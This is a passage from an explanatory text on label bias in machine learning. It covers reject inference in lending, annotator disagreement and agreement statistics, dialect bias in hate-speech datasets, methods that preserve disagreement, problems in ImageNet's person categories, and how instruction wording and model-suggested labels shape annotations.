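In *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, Scarone (2026) simulated a similar loop in lending. In each of ten rounds, new applicants arrive, the current model approves those it expects to repay, and the lender retrains it on the results. Scarone compared seven ways of treating the rejected applicants. One ignores them, five are forms of reject inference, and one, called the oracle, uses their true outcomes, which a real lender wouldn't have.

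In one dataset, 22.0% of the whole population defaulted, and the share of defaulters in the training data should have stayed close to that. After ten rounds, the share had fallen to 17.1% when the lender ignored rejected applicants, and risen to 26.8% under simple extrapolation, which labels rejected applicants with the model's own predictions. The model rejects exactly the people it expects to default, so extrapolation labels them all as defaulters, including those who would have repaid. Two other forms of reject inference kept the share about as close to 22.0% as the oracle did.

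Yet simple extrapolation had the highest accuracy and recall (the true positive rate) in all six combinations of three datasets and two learning methods. The oracle was less accurate than ignoring the rejected applicants. Scarone's explanation is that a realistic mix of outcomes is harder to learn. A lender that chose a method by its accuracy would therefore train the model on its own predictions, and would believe that it was improving.

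A measure called Kickout gives a different ranking. It is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid, so a lender that rejects 70 future defaulters and 30 good borrowers scores 0.4. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which tests another form of reject inference, also found a trade-off between standard accuracy and a measure based on Kickout. But calculating Kickout requires the outcomes of rejected applicants. These were available in the simulation because its datasets record repayment for everyone, presumably because some real lender had given them all credit. People whom every lender rejects may behave differently.

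### Approving some applicants as an experiment

As a remedy, Scarone proposes controlled exploration, in which the lender approves a fraction of the applicants it would otherwise reject and tracks whether they repay. In the dataset above, approving all of them lowered accuracy by only 1.5% and raised Kickout by 16%. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) report that approving 2 to 5% was enough to diagnose how severe the loop was, "at near-zero cost".

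The financial cost could be harder to accept than the loss of accuracy. A lender that rejects 1,000 people a month but approves 3% of them anyway makes 30 extra loans, and if half of those borrowers default, it has 15 more bad loans every month. After a year it would have 360 outcomes, enough to estimate the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 5 percentage points. For a minority group that makes up a tenth of those borrowers, it would have 36 outcomes and a margin of error of about 16 points. A small experiment might therefore show that the record is skewed without showing whether it is skewed against that group.

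Exploratory lending also raises ethical objections, because the lender gives loans to people it expects to default, and those who do are left with a debt and a damaged credit history. Borrowers may not know that they were part of an experiment, and could reasonably object to that even if they wanted the loan. But refusing credit also does harm. D'Amour notes that the lender bears most of the cost of a bad loan, while the harm from a wrongful refusal falls mainly on the applicant and never appears in the data. A lender that never explores does not measure this harm.

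The random approvals that Kozodoi and colleagues studied were for small loans, which limits the harm to lender and borrower. A lender could also restrict the experiment to applicants just below the cut-off, though it would learn nothing about those further down. Exploration is much harder to defend in bail decisions, because a dangerous defendant released to gather data may hurt someone who had no part in the experiment and no chance to refuse.

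## Why do annotators disagree, and what is lost when a vote settles it?

An official or a doctor usually records one decision about a person, but developers who hire annotators often ask three or five of them to judge the same example, and the answers often differ. Most developers then combine the answers into one label (aggregation), usually by majority vote. The vote corrects one annotator's slip, but it can also create an error if the outvoted annotator understood the example better than the others.

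### Mistakes, ambiguity and differing standards

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. Annotators get tired, misread a post or rush to earn more. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Other examples are ambiguous. "Nice work, genius" may be praise or mockery, and even a careful annotator can't tell which without the rest of the conversation.

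Annotators can also understand a post the same way but judge it by different standards. One person finds any swearing offensive, while another minds only when it is aimed at somebody. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out as more people vote, but when standards differ, the label reflects the most common one.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected data that help distinguish these causes. They hired three native speakers for each of three Arabic dialects (Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan) to label 6,731 YouTube comments as sexist or not. The annotators got between 95% and 100% of hidden test items with clear answers right, and when they saw a comment again in a later session, they repeated their earlier answer 93% of the time on average. Yet they split two to one on 34% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist,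 so those two must have disagreed on at least 22% of the comments. Carelessness is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that annotators have different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, though they caution that the test items were clear cases and so provide little evidence about borderline ones.

### Measuring agreement

The share of examples on which annotators agree is a misleading figure, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two annotators:

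kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 posts. They both call 20 offensive and both call 60 harmless, and each calls another 10 offensive that the other calls harmless. They agree on 80%. Each answered "offensive" 30% of the time, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say "offensive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of posts and "harmless" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

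Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from the pool of all answers would differ. In the example, the pool holds 60 "offensive" and 140 "harmless" answers, so a random pair would differ 42.2% of the time. The annotators differed on 20% of posts, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.422 = 0.53. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. On a rating scale, it can also count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

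The correction for chance matters in practice. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked people whether tweets could offend anyone and whether the tweets offended them personally. Pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on the first question and 74% on the second, but kappa was 0.48 and 0.30. By the formula above, chance agreement was about 54% and 63%. It was higher on the second question because fewer people took personal offence, so two annotators were more likely to both answer "no" by chance.

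Developers often read a low kappa or alpha as a sign of poor work and retrain the annotators until the figure rises. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, object that this assumes every question has a right answer and every disagreement is a mistake. Alpha also does not reflect who gave which answer. If two of ten annotators dissent on every post, alpha is the same whether the pair changes each time, which looks like noise, or is always the same two people, which looks like a consistent difference of view.

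### Tweets in African American English

The best-known evidence that annotators' answers can produce label bias concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not unique to them. Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in the dialect. Annotators had more often labelled tweets with higher estimates "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

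The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46% of those in the dialect and 9% of those in what the paper calls white-aligned English. For the second classifier, which flagged abusive tweets, the corresponding figures were 26% and 4.5%. The first classifier was still more accurate overall on tweets in the dialect (94%) than on those in white-aligned English (88%). It could reach 94% despite the 46% error rate only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the dialect tweets in the test data offensive, which left few harmless ones to get wrong. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for speakers of the dialect.

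These error rates compare the classifier's output with the annotators' labels, so they don't count any labelling mistake that the classifier copied, as in the hiring example. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The first classifier gave tweets in the dialect an average probability of 39% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. This comparison needs no labels, but Sap and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes people who write in the dialect aren't more offensive on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of gap in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

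An experiment tested whether annotators would answer differently if they knew more about the speaker. Three separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets, and each group gave every tweet five ratings. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw which dialect it was probably in, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. With no extra information, 42.5% of answers about tweets in the dialect were "yes, this could offend someone". That fell to 33% among workers who saw the dialect and 30% among those prompted to consider race. The share who took offence themselves fell from 27% to 18% with the prompt about race, but the smaller drop with the dialect information was not statistically significant.

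So at least part of the bias came from missing information, which is easier to fix than an attitude. But the test shows only that the answers changed. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid looking prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody asked speakers of the dialect whether the new answers were more accurate.

### Annotators' beliefs

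Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English and five were anti-Black. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means the belief score accounts for about a third of the variation in annotators' average ratings of those posts. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants rating them 3.59.

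The findings on African American English are much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Annotators' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating posts in the dialect as racist, which explains under 1% of the variation in those ratings, and no significant correlation with rating the posts as offensive. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as both more offensive and more racist, but the effects were again modest. Black and white annotators did not differ in how they rated the dialect in either study. This weakens the case for hiring more Black annotators as a remedy, at least if a developer hires them for their race without asking whether they know the dialect.

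Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

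### Annotators' backgrounds

Two datasets record enough about their annotators to test for wider differences between groups. POPQUORN, which Pei and Jurgens built, holds 45,000 answers from 1,484 people who match the US population by sex, age and race. For one of its four tasks, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.29). On average, Black annotators rated the same comment about 0.3 points higher than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it about 0.3 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

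Pei and Jurgens also compared the new ratings with the dataset's original scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the originals at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian annotators at about 0.4. They took this as a sign that the original annotators were mostly white, which may be true, but sample sizes could also explain the gap. In a sample that mirrors the US population, each comment gets about six ratings from white annotators and only about one from a Black annotator, and a single rating is much noisier than an average of six. A rough calculation from the alpha of 0.29 suggests that this alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.4, even if the groups had identical views.

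The second dataset, DICES, avoids that problem by collecting far more answers for each example. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, whereas most projects use three to five raters. They recruited for balance across age and ethnic groups. Agreement was low here too. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report an alpha of 0.24 and only a weak link between raters' demographics and their answers. People within a group also disagreed, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by one standard measure of reliability, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer.

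### How much demographics explain

Other studies find that knowing an annotator's background helps little in predicting their answer. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people as sexist or not, and found that annotators' gender and age made no significant difference. The abstract attributes 8% of the variance to demographics, but the paper's own figures suggest a smaller share. Its statistical model divides the variation among tweets (33.7), individual annotators (5.5), language (0.3) and a fixed amount of random error that models of this type always include (about 3.3). The random error makes up 8% of the total and the other three make up 92%, so the 8% figure doesn't measure demographics. By the same arithmetic, the tweet accounts for 79% of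 the variation, and differences between individuals that remain after the model has allowed for their demographics account for another 13%.

The same analysis estimated that the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Such a ratio would matter mainly for borderline tweets. It would raise a 50% chance of being called sexist to 85%, but a 0.1% chance only to about 0.5%, and the model's probabilities for most tweets are far from 50%.

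Xu and Jurgens describe a similar split in the wider literature. Judgements of toxic language often differ with annotators' race, gender and politics, but demographics do not consistently explain answers on less charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are. They cite a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues in which information about annotators' groups did little to improve a model's performance. They also warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

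These results are compatible with those of the Sap and POPQUORN studies. A 0.3-point difference between two groups' averages is real if it recurs over thousands of ratings, but it barely helps predict how one person will rate one comment. Whether the difference affects a label depends on how close the vote is.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose a certain kind of post insults a group that makes up a fifth of the annotators. Members of the group always label such posts offensive, and everyone else always labels them harmless. If five annotators drawn at random vote on each post, the majority label is "offensive" only when at least three of them belong to the group, which happens for 6% of posts. The other 94% go into the dataset as harmless. Paying for 15 annotators per post would make this worse, reducing the share labelled offensive to 0.4%.

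Groups don't have to be unanimous for a vote to override the smaller group's usual judgment. Suppose each member of the smaller group has a 60% chance of calling a post offensive, and everyone else has a 40% chance. A majority of five annotators from the smaller group would label the post offensive 68% of the time, compared with 39% for five annotators from the mixed pool. The usual label changes even though the two groups overlap a great deal and an annotator's group would be a poor predictor of any single answer.

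Instead of counting every vote equally, some methods estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to the reliable ones. The estimate depends largely on how much an annotator agrees with the others. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) warn in *NUTMEG* that a developer who uses such methods may mistake good annotators with a different view for bad ones.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse, in 36 languages, in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025). Most reduce the annotators' answers to a single label. Forty-eight use a simple majority, 27 bring in extra annotators and eight hold meetings to resolve disagreements. Nine drop the examples on which annotators disagreed, which leaves only easier cases and probably makes any model tested on them look better than it is. More than half of the datasets (78) report nothing about who the annotators were. Age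 and gender are each reported in 33, but political leanings in only three, although politics was among the stronger predictors in the 2021 study of annotators' beliefs. For most of these datasets, nobody can check whether the vote overrode a particular group's answers.

### Models that keep the disagreement

Developers can avoid the vote by training on all the answers. The simplest way is to use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who gave each answer. If two out of three called a comment sexist, the target is 0.67. Training then penalises the model by the following amount, where s is that share and p is the model's predicted probability:

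loss = −s × log(p) − (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p, the model's predicted probability for a label, equals s, the share of annotators who chose that label, so the model does best by predicting how divided people will be. Using the majority label instead would set s to 1 for that label, and training would push the model towards certainty even where annotators disagreed.

Soft labels preserve how many people disagreed but not which people. A second method gives the model a separate output for each annotator, on top of shared layers that process the text. The model can then learn that one annotator objects to swearing and another doesn't. This becomes impractical with thousands of annotators who each label a few examples. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, handles more annotators by representing each one, and the groups they belong to, as lists of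 numbers. A single model takes these lists along with the text and predicts how each annotator would vote. The developer picks the jury whose predicted votes decide the label.

The table shows why it can matter who disagreed. A fifth of the annotators belong to the group that the posts mention.

| Share calling the post offensive | Post 1 | Post 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 40% | 100% |
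| Everyone else | 40% | 25% |
| All annotators (the soft label) | 40% | 40% |
| A jury with half its seats for the group | 40% | 62.5% |

A majority vote labels both posts harmless and a soft label treats them as equally doubtful. The jury finds the second post offensive.

Unlike these methods, NUTMEG is designed to separate real differences of view from careless clicks. It assumes that each group has one true answer to each question, and that annotators give their group's answer when they are paying attention and otherwise fall back on a personal habit, such as always clicking "harmless". The program looks for the group answers and attention rates that make the recorded data most probable. If several members of a group call a post offensive and outsiders don't, it infers that the groups differ. If one member disagrees with everybody, and often does so on other posts too, it infers carelessness.

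Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators, split 80% to 20% between two groups, with five answers per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods recovered fewer of the smaller group's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of each annotator's attentiveness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a well-known older method. But the simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so it was bound to do well. NUTMEG also needs many more answers per item when a group is small. With five per item, it was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of annotators, but it would have needed more than 15 to do as well for a group that made up 10%. If five answers were drawn at random, 59% of items would have none from a group that small.

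On real data the gains were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models on POPQUORN and checked how well they predicted the spread of answers within each group. Training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than the alternatives for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Pei and Jurgens had found significant racial differences in those offensiveness ratings, so a gap between groups can be clear on average and still be too small to help a model. Xu and colleagues tested jury learning and several rivals on five datasets. Jury learning was often second best but did much worse on the largest dataset, which has over 107,000 comments. Xu and colleagues' own design, which sends each example through parts of the network that specialise in particular groups, did best on that dataset for every group. On DICES, where demographics predicted little, it did worse than a fine-tuned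 language model.

In the most detailed recent comparison, Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and with one output per annotator. All three versions matched the majority label about equally well. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with one output per annotator. These gains are small, and most of the individual comparisons were within the margin of error. Soft labels mostly moved predictions closer to the annotators' votes on comments that had divided them and further away on comments where they had all agreed, which would also happen if a model simply became less confident about everything.

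They also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, using the annotators' definition of sexism. It matched the majority label slightly better than the trained models, but between 71% and 86% of its errors were comments it wrongly called sexist. Many of these were religious advice about modest dress, which the annotators mostly did not consider sexist. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed 83 to 85% of the time with the two annotators who called over half of them sexist, and 73% with the one who called 35% sexist. Replacing annotators with such a model would remove the disagreement by adopting one side's threshold for what counts as sexist. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group doesn't seem to solve this. Mohammadi and colleagues tried it with four models, and it usually made no difference or lowered accuracy.

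### Choosing whose answer counts

One objection to keeping every answer is that some answers are wrong. POPQUORN includes a reading test in which people highlight the answer to a question in a passage, and those with graduate degrees scored higher. Lower scores on such a test are not a perspective that a model should preserve, so a difference between groups is not enough to show that both answers are legitimate. But the official answer can also be wrong. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 questions on which the crowd's answer did not fully match the official one, and found eight where the crowd was right and the official answer was wrong.

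Aroyo and colleagues used raters' behaviour to identify bad work, and removed 19 of the 123 DICES raters, including people who had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. This catches carelessness without penalising people for unusual views, but it misses attentive annotators who are prejudiced. People who score high on racist beliefs give consistently lower racism ratings to anti-Black posts. If a developer entered them into NUTMEG as a group, the program would record their answers as the correct ones for that group.

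No statistical method can show whether to keep those answers, because that depends on what the label should record. If it should record whether a post would offend the people it is about, the question has a factual answer, and those people are usually the best judges of it. If it should record whether a post breaks a platform's rules, a trained moderator may be a better judge than any group, and detailed written instructions can narrow the range of answers but may add biases of their own. If it should record what the public thinks, the spread of answers is the result. A developer who calls a majority vote "ground truth" usually hasn't said which of these the label should record.

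Critics point out that groups are not uniform, which is a good reason not to treat one annotator as representative of a community. Each team of three in the Arabic study had one woman. A model with one output per annotator can learn how the woman on the Moroccan team votes, but the data cannot show whether her views are typical of Moroccan women. Modelling individuals avoids stereotypes only for the people who took part. This argument does not justify majority voting, though, because the earlier calculation showed that a vote can override the label a group usually chooses even when its members agree only loosely.

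A platform must still either remove a post or leave it up, so the annotators' answers must eventually be combined into one decision. Keeping them separate until then lets the platform choose a threshold or a jury openly, and choose differently for different purposes. It might hide a post from a feed if a quarter of people would object, and ban the author only if nearly everyone would. The choice of jury is political, and critics can dispute it in a way they can't dispute a vote among unknown annotators. Choosing a jury also requires personal data about annotators, although over 95% of the people who rated offensiveness for POPQUORN were willing to provide it.

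A platform could instead send divisive posts to human moderators and automate the rest, but models are currently poor at identifying which posts are divisive. Given one comment that had divided annotators and one that had not, Bazaid and Zubiaga's best model picked the divisive one 67% of the time, compared with about 59% for a simple model based on word counts and 50% for random guessing.

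## How do category lists and instructions bias labels?

Annotators answer the question a developer gives them and choose from the options on the screen, so a badly worded question or a missing option can bias the labels. Hiring more annotators won't remove that bias, because they will all see the same question and options.

### ImageNet's labels for people

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million photos that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image recognition models. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. ImageNet's creators entered each category into image search engines and paid online workers to confirm which results showed it, but the workers had no way to reject the category itself.

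Some of WordNet's nouns for people are insults, and others describe things that nobody can see in a photo. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) gives "alcoholic", "debtor" and "snob" as examples. Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to the problem in 2019 with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied ImageNet's labels to photos of people.

By then the ImageNet team was already reviewing its 2,832 categories of people, as Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them as unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context and the other 1,155 could be offensive in some. Online workers then rated the remaining 1,239 categories from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to picture, and only 158 scored 4 or more. ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed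 about 2,700 categories from the full dataset.

Categories that are hard to picture can produce biased labels even when their names are harmless. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". Most of the photos show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, because search engines return the most distinctive photos for a word and annotators agree most readily on those. ImageNet required more annotators to agree when a category was difficult. This safeguard probably made the bias worse, because annotators are less likely to agree on a photo of a Bahamian in ordinary clothes. Annotators also tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an image contains a certain kind of person, particularly if it fits a stereotype.

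A model can learn such labels well. Yang and colleagues trained one to sort photos into 143 categories of people, and it was right 53% of the time on categories that are hard to picture and 64% of the time on the others. It was right 89% of the time on "ancient", meaning someone who lived in ancient times, largely because many of the photos showed old artefacts and some had no people in them. High accuracy on a category is therefore not evidence that its labels describe people correctly.

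The clean-up left many problems in place. "Daughter" got the highest possible score because most people can picture a daughter, but a photo of a woman doesn't show whose daughter she is. Luccioni and Crawford found "friend" and "stranger" among the remaining categories, and only Black men under "rapper". They also surveyed 65 published models trained on ImageNet. Of the 20 that were published after the cleaned version was released, only one used it.

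### 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University also used WordNet's nouns to build 80 Million Tiny Images, but they collected the photos automatically. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) found that its categories included racial slurs. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

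The creators withdrew the dataset in the summer of 2020, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They decided against cleaning it by hand because, according to their statement (reproduced in The Next Web, 2020), it was too large and people would struggle to recognise what was in its 32 by 32 pixel images. Sharper images would not have helped people check a label like "rape suspect", which a photo cannot confirm.

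The flip rates f and e can't describe the harm from a category named with a slur, because nobody correctly belongs in it. An auditor who only checked whether labels matched photos would miss this problem, so auditors also have to check the list of categories itself. Other datasets may use the same list. ImageNet's team flagged 1,593 categories, and Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of them in another large dataset, Tencent ML-Images.

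### Missing options

A category list can bias labels if it lacks an option that annotators need, even when it contains no offensive words. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets of online abuse and found that annotators for 24 of them had to choose exactly one of several categories. They point out that such a scheme can't properly record abuse aimed at people who belong to more than one group.

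Suppose a dataset contains 50 sexist posts about white women and 50 posts about Black women that are both sexist and racist. The form allows only one answer per post, and annotators mark 40 of the posts about Black women as "racist". Every answer is true, but the labels are heavily biased as a record of sexism because they miss 80% of the sexist posts about Black women and none of those about white women.

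Letting annotators tick several boxes would solve this. Another 54 datasets arrange their categories in levels, and 43 of those begin with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the post is hateful. An annotator who answers "no" usually never reaches the question about whom the post targets. Wang and colleagues also found that 23 of the 135 datasets had no reported definition of what the annotators were looking for.

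### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Developers can ask annotators for their own view or ask them to apply a rule set by someone else. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, gave them all the same 200 tweets, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

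| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference. Annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinion, so they had probably relied on their own opinions too. A developer who supplies a one- or two-sentence definition may believe that the labels follow a rule when they mostly record the annotators' opinions.

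Detailed guidelines produced much higher agreement, but agreement doesn't make labels correct. Suppose the guidelines class a word as hateful no matter who uses it, but members of one group use it among themselves as a friendly greeting. Careful annotators will then label those greetings hateful, and kappa will be high. If they had given their own opinions instead, some would have disagreed, and the developer might have noticed the problem.

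Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing between the two approaches based on how the labels will be used. A platform that enforces a content policy needs annotators to apply that policy, while a researcher studying public opinion needs annotators' own views. They think written rules have an advantage even for people who dislike them, because anyone can read the rules and argue with them.

### Judging facts and judging violations

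A developer could apply a rule such as "no obscene comments" by asking annotators the factual question of whether each comment is obscene, then having a program count every "yes" as a violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly whether the comment breaks the rule.

The researchers invented four rules and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. One group of online workers marked which of three listed features each item had, without knowing about any rule. If a worker marked at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the item broke the rule. A different group read the rule, decided whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled every item.

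| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when people judged only features |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | Much bare skin; text or pictures; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
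| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |

In all four settings, labels were harsher when people judged only the features than when they were asked directly about violations. An increase of 15 percentage points changes the majority label to "violation" for any item that 35% to 50% of people would call a violation if asked directly. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments. It was significant for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

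Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If people wrongly mark each feature 10% of the time, independently, 27% of harmless items will get at least one wrong mark. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The gap remained when they told the feature group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office. In smaller checks, the order of the violation and feature questions made no significant difference, nor did asking about complying with the rule instead of breaking it.

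The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when an answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a skirt short only describes it, but saying that someone has broken the dress code could get that person into trouble.

The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of violations. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted more violations. A model trained on the same kind of label as the test was always likely to do better, so the size of the drop in accuracy is more informative than its direction. The drop was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though these results varied a lot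 between training runs.

This is strong evidence that wording changes labels, but much weaker evidence of label bias, meaning error that differs between groups. In the one comparison between groups, on forum comments, the two models' rates of predicted violations differed by 13.5 points for comments mentioning men and 14.6 points for those mentioning women, so almost all of the extra harshness was common to both groups. The researchers had also picked items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary material.

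Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as the correct labels because a system that enforces a rule is supposed to reproduce them. That is reasonable for school meals, but less clearly so for dress codes, because people may give the benefit of the doubt more readily to some groups than to others. Questions about features might make this less likely. The researchers reply that factual labels can be biased too, as arrests are in COMPAS. They would rather collect new judgements under conditions designed to limit prejudice, which costs more.

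### Examples that annotators copy

Instructions usually include a few worked examples, and annotators may imitate them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language benchmarks for which workers had written the test questions. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the questions workers wrote followed it. In one benchmark on how long events last, every example began with "how long", and so did 88% of the questions.

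To check whether people would ask about time this way anyway, the researchers had graduate students write questions with and without seeing examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a second benchmark, 32% of the questions written with examples followed the usual pattern, compared with 8% of those written without. Only ten people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

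The patterns were as common in the test questions as in the training questions, which hid the problem. When Parmar and colleagues scored models separately on questions that didn't follow the patterns, the smaller version of one model did 7% worse and the larger version 3% worse.

None of this concerned social groups, but the same habit could produce label bias. If every example of hate speech in the instructions is an insult to one religion, annotators may be slower to recognise hatred of another. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. Adding more examples may not be enough, since workers exaggerated the pattern in several benchmarks that gave them relatively many.

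### Suggested labels

To save time, developers increasingly show annotators a label suggested by a language model and ask them to correct it. Annotators may then anchor on the suggestion, meaning they stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among online workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether experts would be less affected.

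Anchoring on a model's suggested labels carries the model's bias into the annotators' labels. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts in one dialect and 10% in another, and annotators accept a wrong suggestion 30% of the time. If they make no other mistakes, they will mislabel 12% of harmless posts in the first dialect and 3% in the second. A developer who later tests the model against these labels will also overestimate its accuracy, because the labels contain some of the model's errors.

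Model suggestions can still be useful because people overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators made their own judgement before seeing the model's, and an expert reviewed the disagreements. The model had identified some examples that the annotators missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. Having annotators answer first prevents the model from anchoring their initial judgement, but it saves less work, and the model may still sway the expert.

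### What better instructions can fix

Better instructions help most when annotators lack information or don't know which standard to apply. Workers in the 2019 study of African American English called fewer tweets offensive once a prompt told them the dialect, though their remaining answers may still have been biased. Clear rules also make errors easier to trace if annotators record which rule they used, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that they usually don't. With those records, a developer who found too many harmless posts labelled hateful could check whether most of the errors came from one badly written rule.

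No set of rules covers every case. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement, so their backgrounds still affect the labels even when the rules are strict. Whoever sets the rules may also ignore the views of the people they affect, unless those people help to write them.

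Instructions also can't supply facts that are missing from the example. An annotator can't identify a debtor from a photo, however carefully the developer defines "debtor". Instructions affect only labels that people have yet to assign, so they can't help a developer who trains a model on past arrests or hiring decisions.

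## How does label bias reach language models?

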